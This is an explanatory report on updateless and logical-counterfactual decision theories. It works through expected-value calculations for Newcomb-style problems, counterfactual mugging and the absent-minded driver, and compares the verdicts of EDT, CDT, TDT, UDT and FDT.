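# Testing updateless and logical-counterfactual decision theories on Newcomb-style selection problems

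## The theories under test and the problems used to test them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, each possible outcome gets a number for how good it is (its utility), which is multiplied by the outcome's probability if the agent takes that action, and the results are added up. Decision theorists disagree about what "if the agent takes that action" means. The disagreement rarely matters in everyday choices, but it does when something has predicted or copied the agent, or when the agent can't tell which of several moments it is living through.

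Newcomb-style problems led to two ideas. The first is to evaluate an action by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure output that action everywhere it runs. The second is to choose a complete plan using the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything, and to keep to that plan whatever the agent later observes. Theorists test both ideas almost entirely on thought experiments.

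### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these thought experiments, and Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced it to philosophers. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state it with the usual payoffs. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B. The contents of box B are now fixed. Dollars stand for utility throughout.

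Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work in the 1960s, treats the action as a piece of news and uses ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

An EDT agent takes one box because doing so is evidence that box B contains $1,000,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the conditional expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while that of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

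Causal decision theory (CDT), which Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and others developed around 1980, counts only what the action brings about. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes it as

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K), summed over K

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. Newcomb's problem needs two of them, "box B is full" and "box B is empty". Call the probability of the full box p. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to exactly $1,000 more whatever p is. So a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning as well as anyone, and the CDT agent typically goes home with $1,000.

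Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference between the two formulas with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination, borrowed from the older literature. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" follows from the fact that Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a claim about a second gunman, and most people reject it. EDT weighs actions with the first kind of conditional and CDT with the second.

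After fifty-seven years of debate, there is no consensus on whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem (Neal, 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). Neal favours taking two, and points out that the problem is physically feasible because it requires only decent predictions. The usual defence of two-boxing is that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that a rational person who meets her is unlucky.

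EDT also has a problem case, called XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out the truth and sends her a letter. It states that he has sent it if and only if exactly one of these holds: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because among people who have received the letter, those who pay have sound houses. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is t, a payer and a refuser both lose the $1,000,000 with probability t, but the payer also loses $1,000 with probability 1 − t.

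### Logical counterfactuals

An agent that took one box and also refused the letter-writer would do better than an EDT or CDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single rule can produce both choices. In their view, an EDT agent who imagines acting differently keeps every correlation between her action and the world, including accidental ones, while a CDT agent discards correlations she has good reason to keep.

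Their example of a correlation worth keeping is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but it would be odd to imagine one displaying a different sum while the other, working properly, still displayed 7336. An accurate predictor is related to the agent in the same way, because the predictor's model of the agent and the agent's own brain work through the same procedure. So when the agent considers taking both boxes, she should imagine her procedure outputting "both boxes", along with everything that follows from that output. She takes both boxes, and the predictor's model of her does too, so box B is probably empty. The expected values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. EDT gives the same values, but its reasoning is different, and in the termite problem this affects the decision. The termites don't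 run or model the agent's decision procedure, so imagining a different output doesn't change whether they are there, and she refuses to pay.

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would hold if a fixed computation had a different output, even though logic determines its actual output. Logical counterfactuals give a clear answer when an agent plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one player defects on a cooperator. A CDT agent that assigns probability p to its copy cooperating expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An agent that reasons about the output of the procedure it shares with its copy compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so it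 cooperates.

Nobody has a satisfactory general account of such claims. If a procedure in fact outputs "one box", then "it outputs both boxes" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 = 7337, and an account must provide a way to determine what else would be different in that impossible case. Ordinary conditional probability can't do this. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that an agent that knows it won't take an action gives that action probability zero, so conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. Ordinary logic can't do it either, because a false premise implies everything. An agent that knows it will take a $5 note can truthfully assert "if I take the $10 note instead, I get nothing", and then use that as its reason for taking the $5 note.

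Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this gap is the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT. They assume the agent is given a correct description of what depends on its output. Soares and Fallenstein allow that questions about logical counterfactuals might not even be meaningful. I think a test of such a theory therefore also tests whatever description, or formal substitute for one, the tester supplies.

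### Policies and updating

The second idea concerns how the agent uses its observations. An updateful agent revises its probabilities after each observation and picks the action that is best by the revised ones. An updateless agent picks a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. It picks the policy that is best by the probabilities it had before observing anything, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it observes.

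McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the updateless rule in two steps. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, compute

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over the ways E that the world might go

where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. Find the mapping f* with the highest value. On receiving input X, return f*(X). The input plays no part in the choice of f*.

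In Newcomb's original problem, the agent sees nothing useful before choosing, so updating makes no difference. It does make a difference in Gary Drescher's 2006 variant, the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see inside both boxes. The predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. Because the predictor usually anticipates this, they will hardly ever see the million.

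An updateless agent compares four policies, since there are two possible sights and two possible actions. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and with M letting her prediction vary with the policy, they are worth:

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| take only B | take both | $990,010 |
| take only B | take only B | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
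| take both | take only B | $10,010 |

So the agent leaves $1,000 behind while looking straight at the million.

Many people find that absurd, yet they often approve of the same kind of choice in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, and nobody can enforce the payment. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents have nothing to gain by paying, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver and leaving box A behind are the same decision, and that people who judge them differently are responding to the framing.

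Their other main argument is that CDT and EDT agents, given advance warning, would both bind themselves to take one box in the transparent problem, while an updateless agent takes one box without needing the warning or the binding. Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that someone who sees the million and takes both boxes is certain to get $1,000 more than if she had taken one, and that the wealth of one-boxers shows only that the setup favours an irrational choice. Demski and Garrabrant raise the more practical difficulty that the agent's earlier self must be able to foresee every situation the policy has to cover.

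### One idea without the other

The best-known theories combine updatelessness with logical counterfactuals, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. Two blackmail cases from Soares and Fallenstein distinguish them. In one, a researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code may release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. An updateless CDT agent, which chooses among policies but is otherwise the same, refuses because it sees that a policy of refusing would cause the researcher not to release the virus.

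The second case, retro blackmail, differs in timing because the researcher analyzes a copy of the agent's original code that he obtained before the agent could change itself. Nothing the agent does now, including adopting a policy, causally affects how that copy behaves in his analysis. The updateless CDT agent therefore treats the researcher's prediction as fixed and pays. An agent that reasons with logical counterfactuals recognizes that it and the copy will reach the same conclusion, so it refuses.

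Timeless decision theory (TDT) does the reverse, evaluating actions by logical counterfactuals but updating on what it observes. A TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its copy. It even pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. In Arbital's analysis, the agent changes the output "pay in the city", reruns the story from that point, and finds that it would have died in the desert. But it won't pay in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money after the agent has lost a coin toss.

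### Who proposed what

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT), which was already under discussion on the forum LessWrong in 2009, and published a long account of it in 2010. Wei Dai grew tired of waiting for that account and set out an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. He describes an agent that has access to its own source code S and an input string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. His proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT), although the post doesn't use the name.

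Dai's first version chose the best output for each input separately, and he later found a bug in it. Suppose two copies of an agent read different numbers, 1 and 2, and win only if one answers A and the other B. Each copy, looking for the best answer to its own number, may choose A. Dai's corrected version, which McAllister's formula expresses, searches over whole mappings from inputs to outputs, so it finds "A for 1, B for 2".

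Both ingredients originated with people other than Dai. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing policies to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994 and cite a similar proposal that Christopher Meacham made in 2010. They credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently arriving at logical counterfactuals.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the name that Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017. The equation in their paper ranges over single actions, though they say in a note that they prefer policies. It never conditions on the observation. What the agent sees only determines which output it imagines changing, the output for "full" or the output for "empty". Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), accordingly read "FDT" as short for updateless FDT, and sort theories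 along the same two axes:

| How the agent evaluates an option | Updateful | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
| By conditioning on it | EDT | updateless EDT |
| By its causal effects | CDT | updateless CDT |
| By logical counterfactuals | TDT | UDT, FDT |

UDT and FDT belong to the same category, but they handle logical counterfactuals differently. In UDT, Dai leaves them to an unspecified faculty of mathematical intuition, while in FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a graph of dependencies and intervene on it.

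### Selection problems

Most of the cases above share a feature that has no settled name in the literature. This report calls them "selection problems", meaning decision problems in which a predictor, a chance event or a loss of memory determines which situation the agent faces or which instance of the agent makes the choice. An agent faces a full transparent box, for example, because of a prediction about what she would do in front of it. Updating matters here because the observation she would update on is partly a product of her own policy.

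In Newcomb's problem, its transparent variant and Parfit's hitchhiker, a prediction of the agent's choice selects the situation the agent faces. The same is true in the virus cases, where only agents who would pay receive the demand. In XOR blackmail, the selection also depends on whether the agent's house has termites, which no policy can affect.

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands one way, the predictor asks the agent to pay. If it lands the other way, the agent receives a prize, but only if the predictor expects that she would have paid. This problem shows the cost of being updateless most plainly, because the agent pays when she already knows she will never get the prize, whereas the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker pays for a rescue she has received.

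In the absent-minded driver problem, which involves no predictor, a driver must choose at a junction without remembering whether he has already passed an identical one. In related puzzles, chance determines which of several people has to decide. The difficulty in these problems is what probability the agent should give to being at one point rather than another. The LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the updateless view as "You're all your copies at once." An updateless agent can avoid the probability question by choosing one rule for all the points.

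### The steps of a test

A test begins with an exact statement of the problem, and the stories leave out more than they seem to. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, the tester has to specify what the predictor predicts. If the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the table of four policies above is right. If the predictor predicts what the agent will in fact do, the problem changes, because an agent may act differently in front of a full box than in front of an empty one.

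Next, the tester works out what each theory prescribes. For EDT and CDT, this requires probabilities and a causal structure. The logical theories also require an account of what follows if the agent has a given output, and two testers with different accounts can get different verdicts from nominally the same theory.

The problem must also be fair for a result to count, meaning that it rewards agents for what they do, or would do, and not for the theory they hold. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of an unfair problem, in which a predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow the rule of choosing whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Those agents would do best, but that wouldn't show that the rule is a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care why anyone takes one box, though defenders of CDT have long complained that it is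 unfair.

Finally, the tester has to choose how to score the theories, and that choice alone can determine which one wins. Among agents already facing a full transparent box, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. But averaged over the predictor's possible predictions, the best one-boxing policy earns $990,010 and the best two-boxing policy earns $11,000. Schwarz can accept all four figures and still consider two-boxing rational.

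## Computing each theory's verdict on counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an agent visited by Omega, a predictor that never lies and can work out what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Omega says that it has just tossed a fair coin and is asking the agent for $100 because the coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent knew nothing about the deal until after the toss, and Omega will never return. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so paying can't be defended by appeal to parallel worlds where it landed heads. According to a commenter on the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a similar case in 2007, which came from someone named Korff.

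### The tree and the sums

The problem forms a tree that begins with the coin flip. On the tails branch, the agent chooses between paying, which ends at −$100, and refusing, which ends at $0. On the heads branch, she makes no choice and gets $10,000 if Omega predicts that she would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise. Omega's prediction therefore links the two branches, whereas in an ordinary decision tree a choice on one branch doesn't affect the payoffs on another.

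Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Once the agent has seen tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Neither comparison is close. Before the toss, paying is still better with a biased coin if the probability of heads is above 1/101, or with a fallible predictor if it is right more than 50.5% of the time. After tails, refusing is better by exactly $100 regardless of the size of the prize, which is paid only after heads.

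### What each theory prescribes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott et al.) gives formulas by which an updateful agent compares the options after learning that the coin landed tails, while an updateless agent compares them before the toss.

An EDT agent conditions on tails and on her action. Paying is strong evidence that Omega predicted she would pay, but after tails no money depends on the prediction. She compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. A CDT agent reaches the same figures because paying causes only the loss of $100.

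An updateful FDT agent reasons with logical counterfactuals, so when she imagines refusing to pay, she imagines that Omega's model of her also refuses. But she also holds fixed that the coin landed tails, and in that case the model's output doesn't affect her payoff, so she refuses like the others.

An updateless agent evaluates the rule "pay if asked" over both branches and calculates an expected value of $4,950. She gets the same result whether she evaluates the rule by conditioning on it, by its causal effects or by logical counterfactuals. The table lists this result with the verdicts that MacDermott and colleagues give for two other problems.

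| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | cooperate | refuse |
| CDT | two boxes | defect | refuse |
| Updateful FDT | one box | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless EDT | one box | cooperate | pay |
| Updateless CDT | one box | defect | pay |
| FDT, UDT | one box | cooperate | pay |

Only the last column splits exactly between updateful and updateless theories.

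The entry for updateless CDT assumes that Omega examines the agent as she is when she adopts her policy. If Omega worked from an old copy of her code, as the researcher does in retro blackmail, an updateless CDT agent would treat the prediction as fixed. Let p be the probability that Omega expects her to pay. Paying is then worth $5,000p − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000p, so she refuses. An updateless agent that also uses logical counterfactuals still pays.

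An updateful agent could also pay if she suspected that she was a simulation Omega was running to make its prediction. If she is the simulation, paying earns her real self $10,000, so she should pay whenever she gives that possibility a probability above 1/101. This changes the problem, though. Omega might predict her without simulating her, and if it does simulate her, she needs a way to decide how likely she is to be the simulation.

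### The hidden-card game

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure, but without a superhuman predictor or an eccentric offer. Alice receives a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High. They play only once. Bob reasons well about Alice, but he is in the next room and can't read her face.

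Bob does best by stating what he believes. If he thinks the card is High with probability q and states probability p, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Alice therefore wants him to believe that the card is Low.

Suppose she is looking at a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, so an updateful agent shows it. But Bob can foresee this, and if Alice always shows Low cards, he knows that a hidden card is High. Her expected losses under the two policies are:

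Always hide: Bob says 1/2, and she loses (1/2)² = 25¢ with either card.

Show Low, hide High: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = 50¢.

Showing only High cards, or showing every card, also costs 50¢ on average. An updateless agent therefore always hides her card.

The Low card corresponds to tails. Alice gives up 25¢ by hiding it so that, if she had drawn a High card, she would have lost 25¢ instead of $1. The benefit on the other branch is three times the cost, compared with a hundred times in Nesov's problem. Alice's choice is also more familiar than the one in his problem, since someone who speaks up whenever she has nothing to hide reveals by her silence that she is hiding something.

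### Should the agent pay?

The simplest argument for paying is that the agent would have promised to pay if she had heard about the deal before the toss. Nesov describes how she could have made the promise binding by signing a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses Omega. But she made no promise and signed no contract, so defenders of paying have to explain why a promise she would have made should matter now.

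One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* argues for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells the agent that she would have received $10,000, but it predicted she would refuse to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked. Another commenter objects that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, because Omega has already said that the coin landed tails, and the game will not be repeated.

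A second argument is about agents that can rewrite themselves. If such an agent expects a mugging tomorrow and hasn't seen the toss, it maximizes ordinary expected utility by becoming an agent that pays. A commenter on another LessWrong post concludes that theories that recommend refusing aren't worth studying, because an AI wouldn't keep them for long. The argument is a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to guide a whole life, since an agent following the theory would choose to abandon it. The argument is weaker against someone who first hears of the deal after seeing tails, because by her present probabilities, rewriting herself to pay would cost her $100 and gain her nothing.

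The case for refusing is that the agent knows she gets nothing for her money, because the $10,000 belongs to a branch that didn't happen. LessWrong's entry on the problem credits Nesov with the point that Yudkowsky's slogan "rationalists should win" could support keeping the $100. It also reports Yudkowsky's view that most people agree to pay if Omega is a regular part of the world and often makes such offers. That framing probably works because it changes the payoffs. With repeated offers, a reputation for paying earns the agent real money later.

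The same difficulty affects an everyday version that a commenter proposes. While the agent is out, a friend spends $100 to buy her one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw. The ticket loses, and he asks for his money back. The ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it, and most people would repay him. But repaying him also preserves a friendship and encourages future favours, and his decision to buy the ticket didn't depend on predicting that she would repay him if it lost.

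### Who receives the gain

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases by who benefits from the updateless choice. In "all-upside" updatelessness, the agent benefits in the situation she is actually in. Demski's example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which the agent can work out the predictor's reasoning for herself. Counterfactual mugging involves "mixed-upside" updatelessness, because the gain goes to another possible self that the agent no longer believes in. The claim that paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on the prior, the probabilities the agent starts with.

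A commenter objects that the gains go to different possible selves in both cases. The commenter thinks the cases differ because an agent who sees tails exists whatever she does, whereas an agent in Agent Simulates Predictor can make her present situation impossible by acting differently. Demski accepts this and restates the distinction as one between all-upside choices, where ruling out possible worlds is definitely an improvement, and mixed-upside choices, where it is a gamble.

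In a symmetric version of the mugging, Omega asks the agent for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 either way, and one who always refuses gets nothing. Someone who refuses in Nesov's version can still agree to pay here, because here she gets something back. Her willingness to pay therefore doesn't have to mean that she cares about branches that didn't happen, though some people take the case as evidence that rational agents do.

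### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Omega could use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, counting odd as heads and even as tails. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit might give each outcome a probability of 1/2, and the calculations then give the same results as before. But unlike the coin flip, the digit couldn't have been different. An updateless agent has to choose her policy as if she didn't know certain facts of arithmetic, and there is no agreed rule for how much arithmetic she should treat as unknown.

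The agent needs to use enough of her knowledge to understand the problem, but not so much that she already knows the digit. In Demski's example, the mugging depends on whether a large, random-looking number is prime. The agent knows many shortcuts for testing primes, and it isn't clear how many she should apply before choosing a policy.

Using Omega's state of ignorance instead of the agent's own doesn't solve this. Demski points out that Omega might give a high probability to a world that the agent considers extremely unlikely, and she shouldn't pay $10 in the real world for $1,000,000 in that one. How Omega picks its question also matters. Paying is a bad policy if Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers prizes if they are true, but it may be a good policy if Omega is equally likely to pick true statements, even when this one turns out to be false.

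One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tried to show that an updateless agent pays in the logical version of counterfactual mugging. The agent can search only short proofs, while Omega can search medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate her. Determining the digit requires a long proof. For each action, the agent looks for a short proof of what she would get under each value of the digit and adds the two amounts. She then takes the action with the highest total.

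A short proof shows that paying gives −$100 + $10,000 = $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if it gave $0 + $10,000, which would require Omega to have a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. But if she refuses, Omega can prove by simulation that she refuses. Together, those proofs would show that the digit is odd, which is supposed to require a long proof. So she never finds a proof that favours refusing, and she pays.

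The commenter also found a flaw in this result. We know the digit is hard to settle, but the agent can't prove that it is. As far as she can tell, there may be a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. A false premise implies anything, so "If the digit is even, she pays" would then be provable for every agent, and Omega would reward them all. She pays only because she can't work out what would happen if she refused.

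Demski suggests that the agent could estimate how hard the digit is from experience or from cryptographic assumptions. The commenter agrees that this might work. The agent could then think for a short, fixed time, choose a program and follow it from then on. But if she thinks too briefly, her early probabilities may be so poor that she chooses a terrible program.

### Repeated requests on one toss

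*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a version in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. A UDT agent pays forever, because under its prior each payment adds $4,950 to the expected value of its policy, before any discount for delay.

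By the hundredth week she has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch she has known for almost two years to be unreal. Demski expects that many readers who would pay once will have doubts by then, and stronger doubts if Omega used a digit of pi.

A smaller example, in which an agent starts with $500 and Omega comes five times, shows how she could pay sometimes without paying forever. Demski treats the two branches as parties to a negotiation and applies Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. Here Demski assumes each branch would have $0 without one. The averages in the table assume a fair coin.

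| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

The average is highest if she pays all five times, while the product is highest if she pays twice. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy. It depends heavily on the assumption that the branches have $0 without an agreement, whereas on tails she could refuse and keep her $500.

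### Where the prior comes from

Every calculation in favour of paying uses a prior of 1/2 for heads. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) identifies this as the probability for someone who hears about the problem before learning the result. Nesov's agent was never in that position, because she learned about the deal and the result in the same conversation. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski acknowledges that the person posing the problem has to construct a suitable prior from the story. If that prior already takes tails as given, UDT refuses to pay.

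A broader prior can also change the verdict. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, a being that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Another commenter assumes a payment one tenth the size of the prize and gets a limit of 9/29, or about 31%.

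Defenders of paying reply that the agent has met Omega and has no reason to expect No-mega. But an updateless agent doesn't use that meeting as evidence when she chooses her policy. A better reply is that she had no more reason to expect No-mega than a being with the opposite habits, so the two cancel out, though this doesn't hold for every prior she might have.

Demski's Lizard World is a case where they don't cancel. The agent's prior gives a 50% chance that she will find herself among lizards who reward anyone whose policy is updateful. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, a UDT agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth, even after seeing conclusive evidence that she is on Earth. If the probability of Lizard World is only 1%, a reward above $490,050 has the same effect. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world she is in, and a broad prior will contain many possibilities like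 this one.

Demski therefore considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent may delay updating on an observation but must eventually do so. The agent would then stop paying for an old toss, but could still pay when Omega presented a new one, because the agent wouldn't yet have updated on it.

The obvious objection is that an agent that updates at all has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replies that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged, and that one with a broad, ignorant prior would probably rewrite itself too. Updateless choices are best if the prior is good, and in a thought experiment we assume that it is.

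### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, offer a more limited change for agents who failed to think of some relevant possibility. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the possibility when it occurs to her and keeps to her plan. An open-minded one works out what prior she should have started with had she thought of it, then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with what she has already done. This differs from ordinary updating because she doesn't change her probabilities to fit what she has observed.

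Open-mindedness alone therefore gives her no reason to refuse Omega, because she had always known that the coin might land tails. But suppose Omega hasn't vouched for the coin, and seeing tails makes her think of two-tailed coins for the first time. She decides she should have given the coin a 20% prior probability of being two-tailed. The probability of heads is then 40%, and paying has an expected value of 0.4 × $10,000 − 0.6 × $100 = $3,940, so she still pays. She would refuse only if the revised probability of a two-tailed coin were above 99/101, or about 98%.

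Macé and colleagues use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or carry on. Alice's opponent predicts her perfectly and moves first. If he expects her to carry on whatever he does, he swerves, and she gets 0. If he carries on, she gets −1 if she swerves and −10 if they crash. Alice plans to carry on whatever he does.

Then she sees him carry on, and it occurs to her that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If she decides that the prior probability of a crazy driver should have been c, carrying on is worth −10c and swerving is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above 1/10.

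A sane opponent can exploit this by deliberately driving on to make her think of crazy drivers. A closed-minded Alice would be immune to this trick, but would crash into every driver who really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no policy in this game can be both unexploitable and best by her revised prior. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) goes further by changing how much weight the agent gives to possibilities she already knew about. The method divides the prior into hypotheses, takes the updateful policy as the default, and chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that default. A hypothesis like Lizard World therefore can't determine the agent's behaviour on Earth unless the Earth hypothesis also gains. But the method has trouble when two hypotheses are so directly opposed that whatever benefits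 one harms the other. The product can then never rise above zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer even an improvement that affects neither of them.

The result in counterfactual mugging depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, refusing is the default, and the agent sticks to it because paying would lose $100 under the tails hypothesis and the heads hypothesis provides no way to compensate for that loss. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis covering both outcomes, she pays, because paying raises the expected value under that hypothesis by $4,950.

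## Computing verdicts when the agent cannot tell its occasions apart

Unlike the agent in counterfactual mugging, the absent-minded driver doesn't know which decision point he is at when he chooses. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the problem. The driver is sitting in a bar, planning his trip home. He lives at the second exit of a highway, and getting there is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

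The LessWrong page *absent minded driver dilemma* treats the driver's problem as Newcomb-like, even though nobody predicts his choices, because his two decisions are correlated. The correlation comes entirely from his poor memory.

### The best plan

At the bar, the driver can only choose one rule for both exits. "Always exit" gets him 0 and "always continue" gets him 1. He does better with a biased coin that he tosses afresh at each exit. If b is the probability that he continues, he gets home with probability b(1 − b) and reaches the motel with probability b², so the plan is worth

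V(b) = 4b(1 − b) + b² = 4b − 3b²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6b, which is zero at b = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3, compared with 5/4 for flipping a fair coin.

It is unusual for randomizing to help a lone decision-maker. Piccione and Rubinstein repeat a proof by Isbell from 1957 that it can do so only if the agent may face the same situation twice in one run without knowing it. (Vladimir Slepnev later wrote a coin-flip version of the driver, which theorists have translated into provability logic.)

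An updateless agent needs no further calculation. He chooses b = 2/3 at the bar and randomizes with that probability at every exit, without considering which exit he is at.

### Reconsidering on the road

Suppose first that the driver has no coin, so his best plan is to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that his plan takes him past both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. But if he is a driver who exits, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first exit and he should continue, which restarts the same reasoning.

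The conflict survives when he has a coin. On the plan b = 2/3, he meets the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, three in five of the exits he meets are first ones, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now reconsiders b and assumes that his new choice will apply both here and at any exit still to come. Its value is

3/5 × (4b − 3b²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3b)

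where 4 − 3b is what he expects if he is already at the second exit. This is highest at b = 1/3, where it comes to 9/5, compared with 8/5 for keeping to 2/3. More generally, if he gives probability α to the first exit, the best b is (7α − 3)/6α (or 0 if that is negative). It equals 2/3 only when α = 1, which would mean he was sure he hadn't passed an exit.

So he wants to change his plan, even though he knew all along that he would reach an exit and his preferences are the same. The change would also make him worse off, since a driver who used b = 1/3 from the start would average only 1. He would then want to change the new plan too. A driver who continues one time in three should give probability 3/4 to being at the first exit, which makes the best b 1/2. If he keeps revising in this way, he approaches b = 4/9, the only value he would not want to change once he is on the road. Its expected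 payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19.

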